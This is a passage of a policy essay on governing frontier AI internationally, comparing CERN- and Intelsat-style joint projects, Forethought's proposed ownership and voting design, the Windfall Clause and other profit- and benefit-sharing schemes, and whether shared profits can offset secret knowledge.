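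A CERN-like laboratory would do the most to prevent a monopoly on knowledge, because anyone could read what it found. Belfield points out that frontier AI has far more military uses than particle physics and that spies would have far more reason to target it. He thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. The laboratory could publish most of its science and withhold dangerous findings, but its staff would then know important things that the public didn't.

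The European Union has adopted the part of this idea that is easiest to share, the computing power. It plans a set of very large computing centres, each with about 100,000 AI chips, for European researchers and companies. Each user could keep its own models and findings.

Bengio's network would need a lot of money to build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding the cost of training models on it. The laboratories could instead study models that companies had built, but they would depend on those companies for access. No such network exists, though in 2025 Bengio started a single nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors.

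### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the US signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, two years after Congress approved the idea. The system covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

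The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreements ensured that it would keep more than half. Important decisions needed 12.5% beyond the American share, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. On questions such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them forever. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

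Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would receive 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%.

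Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States, with 52%, could settle ordinary questions alone. A major decision, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement could matter more, because the United States might reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would still need five other founders to agree.

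The plan has physical safeguards in case a founder ignores a vote. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use a switch to shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require the consent of six of the nine founders.

These safeguards protect the model better than they protect its insights. Researchers who learned a better training method during the project would still know it after the data centre was switched off. If they were American, their government could leave and use the method in a new project at home. The other founders could do the same if they knew the method and had enough chips, but under this plan they might not know it. The draft treaty promises members profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips. Intelsat's members also had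 free access to all its inventions and technical data.

### Would a joint project concentrate power further?

Belfield's partnership would give allies less power than the Intelsat-like project. He expects the US government to inform and consult them but make the final decisions. Their main protection would be their ability to leave and take their money, researchers and chip-making equipment with them. Dutch and Taiwanese companies are very hard to replace in advanced chip production.

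That protection would weaken as the project succeeded, because an ally's departure would set the United States back much less once it had enough chips and knew how to use them. Britain and Canada learned this from the American bomb project during the Second World War. Belfield notes that they contributed research and scientists but had no part in the project's decisions and no access to the bomb afterwards.

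Belfield concedes that the partnership "would be a concentration of power". If the American government steered the best chips to it, perhaps four frontier projects would become one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and that Congress and the courts could supervise a public project. He also thinks that a project shared by several democracies would be harder to misuse than one run by a single government, since a leader would have to hide a plot from all of them.

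Forethought's coup report still warns that a single project, with no competitors, would have less reason to offer outsiders its best models, and that nobody else would know enough to check those models for secret loyalties. Forethought's later plan nevertheless tentatively favours an international project, partly because each member would demand protection against the others. That is a good reason to prefer a joint project to an American government project, but a weaker reason to replace several competing companies, because competitors can also check one another.

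A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* had the opposite worry, that a project with many members couldn't keep the technology from spreading. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging atomic spy, joined the American bomb project from Britain. Forethought would limit the founders to a few countries, most of which already exchange intelligence or make essential parts for chips, and would give later members less access. This would reduce leaks but leave out most of the world.

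Sharing control could also make a project too slow to act. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that if countries might fail to cooperate against a deadly technology, it could be better for someone to have a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stabilise the world. A project that needs six governments to agree might not be able to use its advantage this way. But a government that could act alone to prevent a catastrophe could also use that power for worse ends, and the rest of the world would have to trust it not to.

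By December 2026 no government had created a joint frontier project of this kind. Forethought thinks that a sudden change in political opinion might lead governments to set one up quickly, and that it is worth having a detailed plan ready.

### Sharing the money

Other proposals leave companies in charge but share their profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to world economic output. The table shows their illustrative brackets, with dollar amounts assuming a world economy of $120 trillion.

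| Annual profits as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profits in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. A company that made $2 trillion would give nothing from the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion from the next $1.08 trillion, and $160 billion from the last $800 billion. The total would be about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profits. A company that made $200 billion would give $800 million.

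O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign early because they would gain goodwill and probably never have to pay much. But a company that became rich enough to owe a lot would have strong reasons to avoid paying, for instance by moving profits to a related company. The contract could cover related companies, and a court could enforce it. These safeguards would work against a very profitable company that still has to obey courts, but not against one with a decisive strategic advantage.

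No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which limited investors' returns and assigned any excess to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The companies would hold the models, and directors and shareholders would govern the companies within rules set by the host government. Investors could leave by selling their shares. The proposal includes protections for investors because the host government could cheat them by seizing the company.

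The proposal is presented as "very imperfect" but more practical than a new Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Much of it already exists, since people in many countries can buy shares in Google's parent company. But people need money to invest, so the poorest would gain the least. A government or charity could buy shares for them, but they would still have little influence over a company whose founder controlled most of the votes.

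*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, describes a wider set of choices, in which richer countries could share money, access to AI products, or the resources others need to build their own AI, such as chips. Sharing chips would do the most to make the recipient independent, but it could also help a hostile government develop dangerous AI. The supplier could set conditions on their use, though this would leave the recipient less independent.

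Under Forethought's plan, non-member countries would share 10% of the project's profit, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, each country would get about $263 million, plus $6.25 for each inhabitant. A country of 10 million people would receive around $326 million a year, which would pay for a useful computing centre but only about 7% to 11% of a cluster of 100,000 chips.

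### Can money or products make up for secret knowledge?

Sharing products works well when people need only the result of an insight. If a company learned from its model how to cure a disease, patients would benefit from a cheap medicine even if nobody else knew how the company had found it. They would depend on the company to keep the price low, but a contract could require this.

Sharing profits works badly when the danger comes from the knowledge itself. A hospital that uses a weak cipher needs to know which cipher to replace, and a payment from the company that found the weakness wouldn't protect its records. A share of the winner's profits wouldn't reverse an election lost to secret methods of persuasion. There might not be any profits to share, since a developer that used its insights for political influence could become very powerful without ever reaching the first bracket of the Windfall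 Clause.

Sharing profits barely reduces a lead that comes from capability insights. A company that gave away 8.5% of its profits would keep the rest, along with everything it had learned. Other countries could spend their share on their own research, and falling costs would help. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. But a country that reproduced one would have a model like the leader's old one, while the leader studied a new one.

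Sharing gains can make a monopoly less dangerous by giving rivals less reason to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 under full enmity. If a share of the gains made losing half as bad for its rival, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. But the rival would have to believe that it would receive its share, and a promise is least believable when the winner might become too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. Handing over shares, chips or copies of findings in advance is more convincing than promising money later.

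Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for sharing knowledge itself, because its members had a right to its technical data. However, that right covered a commercial system. The American military built separate satellites for its secret communications, and US export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information about them. An AI project could give its members the same right to findings in medicine, mathematics and most other sciences. Members would probably resist sharing findings about weapons and code-breaking, where exclusive possession could give one member the most power over the rest.
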